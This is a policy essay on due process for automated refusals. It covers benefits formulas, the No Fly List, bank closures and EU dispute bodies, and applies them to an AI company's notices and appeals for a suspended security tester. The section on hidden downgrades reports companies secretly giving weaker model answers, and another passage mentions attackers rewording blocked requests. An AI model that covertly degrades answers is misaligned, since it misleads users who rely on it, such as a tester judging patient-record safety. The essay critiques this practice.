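When recipients asked why they had lost hours, nurses told them the computer had decided, according to Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018). The lawsuit later revealed that the software used a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes, and that it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. A recipient could not have found either mistake by checking her own answers.

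In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the formula, which covered about 8,000 people, because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it (Associated Press, 2018). The state could still bring the formula back by announcing it properly. Federal officials refused to let nurses use their discretion instead, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The state then adopted the formula under an emergency rule. The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned a contempt order against the department in 2019, although two dissenting justices thought the department had evaded the judge's ban.

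A case in Idaho dealt more directly with what people should be told when their own care budgets are cut. Assessors entered each person's needs into software, which adjusted a starting figure to produce a yearly budget. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, among other changes. The state sent people a copy of their calculation but didn't explain why the total had fallen since the previous year. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented them, says the state called the reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose its formula.

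Judge B. Lynn Winmill found that people had received only a "general explanation that several factors may have affected their individual budget", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed in 2015 that the notices were inadequate. The court required enough detail for the affected person to "prepare a responsive defense", Courthouse News Service reported.

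Winmill rejected a later version of the notice in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), in the federal district court in Idaho. On the new form, an assessor could tick a box to say she had "observed or verified" that someone's abilities had improved. The form did not clearly require her to say so if she had relied on another person's comments. Winmill suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with an explanation required for "verified". An AI company's notice would have the same problem if it told the tester that the company had "verified" a violation without saying how.

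The formula was also unreliable. The state started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733 to build it. Officials estimated that it gave 10% to 15% of people too little. When the state still offered human reconsideration, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. Winmill held that the unreliable formula itself violated due process. He ordered the state to plan how it would improve the formula and test it regularly, to define the vague "health and safety" standard for increasing a budget, and to find each person a suitable helper before confirming a cut.

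The ruling also covered the copyrighted booklet that assessors used to score people's abilities. Its publisher feared that disclosure would let people prepare their answers. The state let people look at their questions and responses, but not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. Winmill concluded that these limits made scoring errors impossible to prove, though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He ordered access to the parts people needed and suggested a court order to keep them confidential.

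An AI company could similarly let an appeal reviewer see, in confidence, how a classifier handled the tester's requests.

Openness about the formula did not quickly produce a fair one. The state agreed in 2016 to make its methods public and develop a new system. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, the state has yet to put a fair system in place, and the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

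### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have long had to explain their decisions, though they can keep some details of their methods private. Under Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit notices, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low is not enough. But the lender does not have to explain how each factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how many years she needed.

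The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this rule to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). Lenders had to give specific reasons even if their model was too complicated for them to identify those reasons, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains. In effect, lenders could not lawfully use a model to refuse applicants if they could not explain its refusals. The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B, but lenders can no longer rely on the circular for the bureau's interpretation of it.

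An AI company may have the same difficulty with a classifier. It could use another program to estimate which words caused a flag, but a wrong estimate would lead the tester to respond to the wrong accusation. It would be safer to tell her which request the classifier flagged and under which category. If the company cannot say even that much about a suspension, a person should establish the reasons before the suspension becomes permanent.

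### The No Fly List

The US government keeps a list of people who may not board commercial flights to, from or within the country because it suspects they are terrorist threats. Until 2015, travelers who complained received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. One of them, Stephen Persaud, spent five days on a boat and four on a train to get home for the birth of his second child.

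Persaud and other travelers sued in *Latif v. Holder*. In its *Opinion and Order* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon held that the government had violated their right to due process. The government could list someone on "reasonable suspicion", a low standard of proof, and people who did not know the reasons could not correct even simple errors. The court gave the example of Ibrahim, a student whom the government had listed through human error in 2004. The government removed her soon afterwards but did not discover the mistake until 2013, and she had trouble with visas for years.

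Judge Anna Brown let the government design a new process and suggested that it could summarize its secret reasons or show them to a lawyer with a security clearance. If the government wanted to withhold more, it would have to justify doing so in each case, and a court could review the decision.

The government now tells people who complain whether they are on the no-fly list. According to *Khalid v. Blanche* (Henderson, 2026), a listed person can then ask for the reasons and an unclassified summary of the evidence, and send a reply. The head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision, which a court can review. Confirming that someone is on the list reveals little, since an attacker could find out by trying to board a plane.

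In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), Judge Fisher of the Ninth Circuit held that the government may withhold a reason only if it is classified and truly affects national security. There must also be no reasonable way to reduce the unfairness, such as providing a summary or disclosing the reason to a lawyer with a security clearance. He also expected courts to examine the government's claims critically.

But the test did not guarantee useful reasons. The government told one of the four plaintiffs only that it had concerns about "the nature and purpose" of his 2010 trip to Yemen, not what he had supposedly done there. The court still ruled for the government. It had read the classified evidence, accepted the need for secrecy, and thought further disclosure would not have helped the plaintiffs. The ACLU (2019), which represented them, complained of "overblown secrecy claims" and pointed out that none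 of the men had ever been charged with a crime.

People may need reasons even after a restriction ends. The government removed Yonas Fikre from the list in 2016 without saying why it had put him there, and then argued that his lawsuit was over. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for similar conduct. If an AI company restored the tester's account without explanation, she would not know whether testing her next client's login page might get her suspended again.

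### The gist requirement in Europe

European courts have been firmer about the minimum a person must know. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates could see the secret evidence against the suspects but generally could not discuss it with them. The court held that each suspect needed to know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

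Some of the government's allegations were detailed enough, such as claims that suspects had met named people at particular times and places. In two cases, however, it disclosed evidence that the men had moved money but kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism, so the men could not answer the most important part of the accusation. The tester would have the same problem if a company told her which requests it had flagged but not that it suspected her of working without the hospital's permission.

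Later that year the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this requirement to orders restricting suspects' movements. The suspect had to know the gist of the case, even if the secret evidence was very strong. Lord Hoffmann accepted the European decision as binding but thought it was wrong. His concern was reasonable, because the government might have to choose between exposing a source and lifting restrictions on a dangerous person. But evidence can look overwhelming because nobody has heard the suspect's explanation.

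The EU's Court of Justice distinguished between reasons and evidence in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). Britain had refused to admit a dual French and Algerian citizen on security grounds. The court held that he must be told the essence of the grounds, but that the government could withhold evidence if security strictly required it.

These cases do not give a refused AI user a right to the gist. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court did not require the Home Office to give it to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and claimed discrimination, partly because his liberty was not at stake. Losing access to an AI model is more like losing a clearance than being detained. But a company could easily choose to tell refused users at least the gist, since the case against a user will often consist mostly of her own requests.

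### When banks close accounts

The UK requires banks to explain many account closures. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) covers open-ended contracts made on or after April 28, 2026. A bank ending one of these contracts must usually give 90 days' notice. It must also explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them and tell her how to complain. Larger businesses can agree to give up these protections.

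HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) says the purpose is to help customers challenge decisions or find another provider. It estimates the cost to providers at £76.1 million over ten years.

The exceptions for crime are broad. A bank does not have to send the notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the account in connection with serious crime. The Treasury first proposed requiring reasonable belief, but lowered the standard after the industry objected. An innocent customer whom a bank suspects may therefore learn neither the reason nor how to complain. Banks have a special need for secrecy, because telling a customer about a money-laundering report can be a crime in the UK.

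AI companies should not copy this exception. It would cover most users suspended over cybersecurity, because companies usually suspend them on suspicion of a crime. The UK's rule for customers who gave false information is a better model. A bank can skip the 90 days if it would have rejected the customer had it known the truth, but it must still send its reasons without delay. An AI company could likewise suspend the tester at once and explain why the same day.

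### Hidden downgrades

A company can also give a user worse answers without telling her, as OpenAI did when it rerouted GPT-5.3-Codex requests and Anthropic did with some answers from Fable 5. She may never find out, whereas the people Michigan accused of fraud found out when the state took their money.

Air travelers have a milder version of this problem. The No Fly List is part of a much larger terrorist watchlist, which had over a million names in 2024, according to Henderson. Being on the larger list can lead to extra searches and more scrutiny of visa applications. But the government's letter to a traveler who complains covers only the No Fly List, so someone who is searched repeatedly may have to guess why.

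Anthropic argues that hidden safeguards are harder to probe and can be narrower. Another serious argument for hiding some restrictions is that an attacker who thinks a weak answer is the model's best may give up or waste days on a program that doesn't work. When a successful attack could kill thousands of people, even a short delay might justify a lot of inconvenience to researchers.

But a skilled attacker can test the program or give the same task to another model, so secrecy works least well against the most dangerous users. Honest users have less reason to be suspicious. Suppose the tester asks whether an intruder could exploit the login flaw, and a deliberately weakened model wrongly answers no. She might tell the hospital that its patients' records are safe, whereas she would have used another tool if the model had openly refused. In biology, a hidden error could ruin an experiment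 or endanger laboratory staff.

Honest users can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. Disclosing in a public document that the company weakens some answers is better than complete secrecy, but a user still can't tell whether to trust the answer she received.

A company may still need to keep an investigation secret temporarily, for example while it traces a group that uses many accounts. In the United States, a judge can let investigators delay telling someone about a search, normally for up to 30 days at first. An AI company could accept a similar limit on how long it waits to tell users that it investigated them. In the meantime, it can refuse dangerous requests without mentioning the investigation, so it does not need to give anyone a false answer.

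### A model notice for the security tester

The amount of detail should depend on the decision. For one rerouted request, the tester needs a label, the category of rule and a way to report a mistake. If the company rejects her application to a trusted-access program, it should name the requirement she missed, such as a business registration at least a year old. A suspension calls for a fuller notice, with much of the information that Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to provide.

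The example below assumes the company has blocked only her cybersecurity and biology work. The email identifies her requests by time and does not repeat them, because otherwise anyone who stole it could learn about the hospital's unfixed flaw.

| Part of the notice | What the company would write | What it may withhold, and who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "On December 3 we suspended cybersecurity and biology work on your account. You can still do other work and download your records." | It may delay the whole notice for up to 30 days during an investigation, if an independent reviewer outside the company agrees |
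| How we decided | "A classifier flagged your requests and our software suspended this access. No employee has reviewed the decision yet." | Nothing |
| Rule | "You may not create a working exploit for a system without its owner's permission." A link leads to the full policy. | Nothing |
| Your conduct | "On December 1, between 1:05 and 4:40 p.m., you asked six times for a program to exploit a flaw in a login page. We have no record of the owner's permission. Sign in to read the requests." | The text of the requests, if someone may have stolen the account; a trained case reviewer approves |
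| Other information | "We also have information that may link your account to another one we suspended. We cannot identify the source." | The source and any details that would expose it; a senior reviewer who played no part in the suspension approves and records why |
| Detector | "We do not disclose the classifier's scores or settings. The person who reviews your appeal can see them." | Scores, thresholds and features; the company's head of safety approves a standing rule |
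| Useful evidence | "Send us the owner's signed authorization and the name of someone there who can confirm it. We will contact them using the organization's public phone number." | Further checks for forged documents; the head of safety approves a standing rule |
| Appeal | "Use this link to appeal, and quote the case number above." | Nothing |

With this notice, the tester would know to send the hospital's letter. A thief would also learn that he needed a letter, but a forged one would not help him much if the company phoned the hospital.

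If the company cannot tell her even the gist of the other information, it should not rely mainly on that information to make the suspension permanent. If it believes that restoring her access could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, it could ask the independent reviewer to approve an exception, and it should tell her that it has withheld a decisive reason.

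## Who should decide an appeal, and how quickly?

The model notice gives the security tester a link to an appeal form. Whether the form helps her depends on choices the company has made in advance: who may appeal, who decides, what that person sees, which side must prove its case, how long a decision can take, what she can do while she waits, and what changes if she wins.

### Appeals, new applications and support tickets

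Unlike an appeal, a new application leaves the old decision on the record, where it may count against the tester later. A support ticket usually goes to someone who can't overrule that decision.

A company can call a process an appeal even when it is none of these. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) retells press reports about Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta closed in September. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again. After that, only chatbots answered her, and they could not solve the problem. It is hard to see how anyone could have considered her side that quickly, especially as Meta had not told her which rule her Facebook account had broken.

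Anyone who loses access should be able to appeal, including the tester's business partner if the company suspends the whole firm. An applicant refused entry to a trusted-access program should be able to appeal if the company misread her documents. If she has new documents, applying again makes more sense.

The company should have the burden of proof in a suspension, because it is taking away access the user already had and it holds the records. The user should have to supply facts that only she can, such as the hospital's permission.

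### What a human reviewer adds

People often accept a computer's answer even when they have the evidence to reject it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

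Experts do this too. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found more encouraging results at an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, which may explain why they did better than the radiologists. Similarly, the hospital's letter, which the classifier did not have, gives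 a reviewer a reason to doubt the classifier.

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. Before an agency adopts a system, he would have the agency show that the system is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

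Green's criticism applies strongly to an employee who approves a classifier's suspensions all day. It applies less to an appeal, where the reviewer gets new evidence and can phone the hospital. But a company could still use the existence of appeals to excuse a bad classifier.

To correct mistakes, a reviewer needs the whole conversation, the rule, the user's reply and the power to restore access herself. Showing her the classifier's result last may also help. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the software made them think first, for example by having them commit to an answer before they saw the advice. People liked these designs less, so a company might have to require reviewers to use them.

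Reviewers' time is the main expense in deciding appeals. ADR Center's *Service Fees*, the price list of an Italian dispute body, allows up to two hours of professional work for a simple case about one piece of content. If a reviewer works 900 hours in six months, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 would take almost 900 reviewers at two hours per appeal, or about 150 at 20 minutes per appeal. A company could spend 20 minutes on a typical appeal and two hours on one like the tester's.

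Reviewers also need to know that disagreeing with the classifier won't hurt their careers. If a reviewer restores an attacker's account, her manager may hear about it when the attack happens, but her manager will probably never know if she rejects an honest user's appeal. Upholding every suspension is therefore safer for her. A company can correct this by mixing test cases with known answers into the appeals she reviews and counting both kinds of mistake.

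### Whether being heard helps people accept a refusal

Appeals may also make people more willing to accept decisions that go against them. In a 1970s experiment by the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, students played a business game in which someone accused them of spying on a competitor. Some had their own lawyer at the hearing, while others depended on one lawyer who presented both sides. Those with their own lawyer were more satisfied whether they won or lost.

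Tom Tyler looked for the same effect outside the laboratory by interviewing 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the police and courts depended more on how fairly officials had treated them than on whether they got the result they wanted. In 2001 Jason Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies, mostly about workplaces, and found a correlation of about 0.5 between how fair people thought a procedure was and how satisfied they were with its outcome. This is fairly strong, but some of it may arise because people who like a result think better of the procedure that produced it.

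In an experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set work targets for 179 students. Some could comment before the researchers chose the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and some not at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who commented too late still thought it fairer than those who could not comment. This supports the worry that users may accept an appeal process that never changes anything.

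The effect may also be weaker online. In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several kinds of appeal against automated social media moderation in a large online experiment. None made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. In 2022 Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people how they would want an algorithm's decision about them reviewed. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. These studies measured reactions to hypothetical decisions, so people who had actually lost their accounts might respond differently. Still, a company that wants users to accept its refusals probably needs to offer more than a text box for written appeals.

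### Europe's outside dispute bodies

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, outside bodies settle disputes over decisions made by social media and other online platforms. This is the largest test so far of independent review of private companies' decisions.

Platforms often reverse their own decisions when users complain. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of reports from very large platforms, found that platforms at least partly upheld 39% of the 45.3 million internal complaints with a known result in the second half of 2025. The rate depends heavily on the kind of service, ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 of those internal complaints.

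Of the 7,770 outside disputes that reached a decision in that period, 85.5% went against the platform. This does not mean that the platforms were wrong that often, because a body may rule for the user when a platform fails to send the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how much this matters. The Dublin-based body received over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and found about half eligible. Its decisions divide as follows:

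| Result | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user, with no evidence to review | 7,378 | 72% |

Users formally won 88% of these cases, but only 59% of those in which someone examined the content. The 59% figure may also be misleading, because users choose which decisions to dispute and platforms choose which evidence to send.

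Appeals against account suspensions, which most resemble the tester's case, went worst. More than 5,000 eligible users challenged a suspension, but by the end of March the Appeals Centre had received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150 cases. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content that had led to a suspension. If so, they could not have properly reviewed those suspensions themselves.

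A default decision also does little for a user if the platform ignores it, and these bodies cannot force platforms to comply. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok handled content as the Berlin body User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Three of the five authors work for a company that sells moderation software and the other two work for User Rights, so they have an interest in the system's success, but they are open about its failures.

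User Rights also gives platforms a chance to reverse their decisions before it rules, and they did so in 35.8% of its completed cases. In these cases the outside body helped without making a ruling, because its involvement led someone at the platform to look again.

The law gives out-of-court dispute settlement bodies 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech telecommunications regulator's guide, *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, took 65 days on average, which would be too long for a security tester who has found an unfixed flaw on a hospital website.

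The platform pays most or all of the cost. ADR Center charges the platform €250 if the platform reverses its decision early, €500 for a standard ruling and at most €1,500 for a complex one. If users had been able to take their appeals against Anthropic's decisions to a body with these fees, and one in 3,000 had done so, as in Europe, there would have been about 130 cases in the first half of 2026, costing some €66,000 at the standard fee. If one in 20 of the roughly 356,000 unsuccessful appeals had gone to that body, the fees would have been about €8.9 million.

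A body that depends on companies for its income needs protection from them. Before certifying the Appeals Centre, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, checked who owned it, whether staff pay depended on results, and whether outsiders could influence cases. *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) explains that the initial money came from a trust that Meta had set up but no longer controlled. The regulator was satisfied that the body was independent of Meta. Meta's poor record of cooperation at least suggests that the money has not made the Appeals Centre lenient towards it.

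### Meta's Oversight Board

That trust also pays for the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its hardest moderation decisions. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on whether particular posts stay up. It can refuse the Board's recommendations but must answer them in public. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), counts more than 200 decisions and reports that Meta has adopted about 75% of over 300 recommendations, at least in part. It calls for AI companies to create similar bodies with irrevocable funding and members whom the company cannot easily remove. *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING* (Carozza) reports that Meta has funded the Board through 2028. Meta cannot take back the money already in the trust, but the Board still depends on Meta to renew its funding.

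In 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on an account ban for the first time. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* describes an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticized how Meta handles bans in general. It said users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal and to see the explanation for a ban after losing their account. It also said an appeal is not effective if the same automated process considers the same information again.

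After Meta chose a case and referred it to the Oversight Board, more than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's terms, many about their own lost accounts. The Board could not help them because its rules do not let users appeal bans to it. Even if they did, 200 decisions in about six years would be far too few for an AI company's appeals. A board like this is better suited to choosing a few cases that expose a bad rule and publishing reasons that the company's own reviewers can follow.

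### Could outsiders handle dangerous evidence?

Most appeals about security work would involve no secrets except the user's own. The reviewer would need the tester's prompts, the hospital's letter and enough knowledge to distinguish a check for an old flaw from a tool for stealing records. The Irish regulator assessed whether the Appeals Centre understood social media rules, so an AI appeals body would need different staff who understand exploits.

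An outside appeals body would also need better security. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube at first sent the Appeals Centre no content, saying the body lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two later agreed on how to share data, and YouTube began sending cases. An AI company could make the same objection with more reason, because the tester's prompts describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. Outside reviewers could read the file on the company's own computers, without being able to copy it. An appeals body can also keep evidence out of a published decision, as the Oversight Board did when it relied partly on details from the threatened journalist but withheld them for her safety.

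Appeals about biology are harder to review because a flagged request might contain a method for making a virus more dangerous, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Few people can judge such requests, and some of them will work for AI companies or the institutions that apply. But the reviewer may not need to see the method. She can often check whether the laboratory exists, whether its biosafety committee approved the project, and whether a vetted specialist thinks the request fits that approval. The specialist could describe the request to her in general terms. If the case still depended on the dangerous details, it could go to a very small panel of vetted scientists with no stake in the result.

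### Access during the appeal

A fast decision reduces the harm of waiting but does not remove it. The company can give the tester one or more kinds of limited access while the appeal is pending.

| Option | What the tester could do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | Write reports, invoices and general code | Spam, or misuse by someone who stole the account |
| Lower-tier access | Analyze logs and check that a patch works | Some help for an attacker, mostly with work that other models can do |
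| Supervised use | Ask for the login test, which a security specialist reads before she receives it | The specialist misses a disguised attack; each request takes staff time |
| Data export | Download past conversations and continue elsewhere | A thief copies the real owner's files |

Only supervised use would let her finish the hospital's test with the suspended model. The company could allow this for that website alone, once the hospital had confirmed the work. Supervision would be too expensive for thousands of users, but it might suit a few cases in which a delay endangers someone else. Data export is the cheapest option and should nearly always be available after an identity check, since it returns material the user already had.

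### After a reversal

If the tester wins, the company should restore her access, extend her subscription by the days she lost, and remove the flags from her record. If the flags stayed, the same six requests could count toward another suspension. When the Appeals Centre found that TikTok had wrongly suspended a Romanian user over one post, it recommended restoring the post and removing the "strike" against the account, and TikTok did so.

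The company should then check whether the same mistake affected other people. Suppose a new version of a classifier wrongly suspends 1,000 security testers. If 3.5% of them appeal, about the appeal rate for Anthropic's bans, there will be 35 appeals. Even if all 35 succeed, 965 testers will still be wrongly suspended. In Australia, tribunals ruled against Robodebt about 210 times, but the department kept using the method because it treated each ruling as a separate case.

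Reviewers should record why they reversed each decision, because a reversal doesn't always mean the rule was bad. If the tester wins because of the hospital's letter, the classifier may have done as well as it could without the letter. When the reason is a faulty rule or classifier, the company can find the other suspensions that came from it and review a sample of, say, 50. If more than a few are wrong, the company should reopen them all, including those in which it has already rejected an appeal. One user says OpenAI refused to do this for people who had appealed early in June. The same method works for wrongful approvals. If a forged letter fools a reviewer, the company should recheck other accounts it approved on similar letters.

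### A two-stage appeal for the security tester

Suppose the company suspends the tester's cybersecurity and biology work on Thursday, December 3, and she appeals the same day. She attaches the hospital's letter and explains that she sent the request six times because the first five failed. She keeps ordinary access and can export her data.

In the first stage, an employee with security training who took no part in the suspension reads the conversation and the letter, and phones the hospital. The company must show that the suspended user broke the rule. It already has her requests, so the case depends on whether she had permission. If the hospital confirms that she had it, the reviewer restores her access.

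If she loses, she gets reasons and has 30 days to ask for a second stage, in which an outside specialist examines the case afresh. In the table, she asks on Tuesday, December 8. If the company or the panel is late, she gets limited access rather than an automatic win. An automatic win is acceptable in a dispute about a photograph, but an attacker should not get help with exploits because a review was late.

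| Deadline | What must happen | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| December 7 | The company's reviewer decides | The case goes to the outside panel, and lower-tier access returns |
| December 10 | The company gives the panel the full record | Lower-tier access returns, and the panel may decide on her evidence alone |
| December 17 | The panel decides and gives reasons | She gets supervised use for the hospital's website if the hospital has confirmed the test |

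The whole process takes two weeks at most if everyone meets the deadlines, and an easy case takes two working days. The panel's decision should bind the company, given how often Meta disregards non-binding decisions. An exception is reasonable if the company has evidence that the user is planning a mass-casualty attack. The company should then have to explain to the panel in confidence why it will not comply.

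The main objection is that attackers will flood the system. They could use AI to write thousands of plausible appeals. At €500 per outside decision, 10,000 appeals would cost the company €5 million. To limit this, the company can allow one open appeal per decision, require an identity check, and group appeals from linked accounts. Software could do the grouping, but only a person should refuse an appeal. The Appeals Centre is also allowed to cap new cases temporarily when it cannot keep up, which is tolerable in Europe because users can go to another body.

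The Digital Services Act lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones. Platforms used this power 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for more than nine-tenths of those uses. YouTube may receive more baseless complaints than other platforms, but it also upholds unusually few complaints, and if it wrongly rejects many of them, it may be cutting off honest people for persisting. An AI company should therefore have someone check a sample of a user's rejected appeals before it bars them from filing more.

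Attackers might also use appeals to learn which stories work, but they would learn slowly. Someone who rewords a blocked request gets an answer in seconds, while an appeal takes up to two working days, requires a verified identity, and ends with a phone call to an organization the attacker doesn't control. A failed forgery also gives the company strong evidence against the forger. The more serious danger is a patient criminal who sets up a real company and has an accomplice confirm the work. A phone call would not catch him, and the first-stage reviewer might well restore his access. The company can limit the damage by approving work only on systems whose ownership it has checked itself, and by watching restored accounts more closely for the first few weeks.

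## What records and outside checks would show whether the system is fair?

Suppose an employee opens the security tester's appeal and finds only the word "suspended" and a date. The employee can still phone the hospital, but cannot tell which requests the classifier flagged, which version was running, or whether a colleague has already looked at the case. Nobody could later work out whether the same fault had affected other people. Recording these details for each decision would solve this. To learn how often the company is wrong, someone must also check a sample of decisions, because most people who are refused never appeal.

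### What the record of one refusal should contain

Early automated benefits systems often kept poor records. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes systems in Colorado and Texas that did not store the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Programmers sometimes changed the rules by accident when they turned them into code. Colorado's software may have applied illegal income limits to breast cancer patients, and it asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) lists the lack of audit trails among the reasons people found such decisions hard to challenge.

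Citron proposed that every system record the facts it used, the people who entered or assessed them, and the rule it applied at each small step. The small steps matter for access gates too, because the tester's suspension might have resulted from six classifier flags and a separate rule that counts them, and the mistake could be in either. The table shows what the company would need to store about her case, with invented scores.

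| Item | In the tester's case | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Input, or a protected copy | Her six requests and any files the classifier read, in encrypted form | Whether she asked for an exploit or something in a file caused the flag |
| Versions | The classifier and usage policy in force on December 1 | Whether the classifier had a known fault, and whether the rule existed yet |
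| Score and threshold | 0.91, with flags starting at 0.85 | Whether the case was borderline |
| Rule | No working exploits without the owner's permission; suspension after six flags in a day | Whether the company followed its own policy |
| Human actions | None before the suspension; then the reviewer's name, the material she opened and her reasons | Whether a person really considered the case |
| Notice | The exact text of the December 3 email, and whether it arrived | Whether the tester had a fair chance to answer |
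| Appeal result | Reversed on December 7, because the hospital confirmed the test | Whether the cause was a bad rule, a bad classifier or missing evidence |

The company should keep each version of its classifier in a form it can run again, because a version number is of little use if that version has been deleted. When someone fails an identity check, the company should store the outside verifier's result next to its own. With both results on file, OpenAI could have answered the applicant who asked only whether its record matched Persona's.

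Citron points out that an audit trail costs money to design but little to run. She adds that the *Mathews* test should weigh such a one-time cost against all the future mistakes it would prevent. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to examine a classifier. That is far too much to spend on one wrongful refusal that cost a user $500, but if the expert finds a fault that caused 1,000 refusals, the examination costs $50 per refusal.

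### Scores that nobody could check

The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated them from students' test results and would not reveal its full method. The district did not check the scores itself. It told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and that the rerun might change everyone else's scores.

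The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the due process claim could go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He thought that if the teachers won, the district would have to stop using the scores this way, but SAS would not have to publish its secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. An AI company could adopt the same rule, keeping its classifier secret but never making a ban permanent because of a score that a reviewer cannot reproduce.

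A Dutch court faced a similar problem in February 2020. The government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from many public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It was used in poorer neighborhoods, and the government did not automatically tell people the system had flagged them. The government also refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could then adjust their behavior to avoid detection.

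The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and immigrants, and the law did not provide enough independent review to make up for the secrecy. The government did not appeal. The ruling does not bind an AI company that refuses a customer, but it suggests that a company may reasonably hide its detector from the public as long as it lets someone independent examine it.

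### Why publishing the code is not enough

Citron wanted agencies to publish their source code, with exceptions for systems such as the No Fly List. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that publishing code is often unnecessary and is not enough to show that a system is fair. Most people cannot read code, and experts miss mistakes in it. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a serious security flaw introduced in 2011 into a program that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The program's code was public, but nobody reported the flaw until 2014.

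Code reveals even less about a classifier that learns from examples, because it shows how the classifier learned but not the rule it learned. Publishing that rule as well would help attackers practice against it, and the tester still could not be sure that the company had used the published version in her case.

Kroll and colleagues suggest methods from cryptography that could settle this last doubt without publication. The simplest is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

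1. Before using a classifier, the company combines it with a secret random number and calculates a short code from the two, a kind of fingerprint.
2. It publishes the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the classifier.
3. If the tester appeals, the company gives the classifier and the random number to the appeals panel in confidence.
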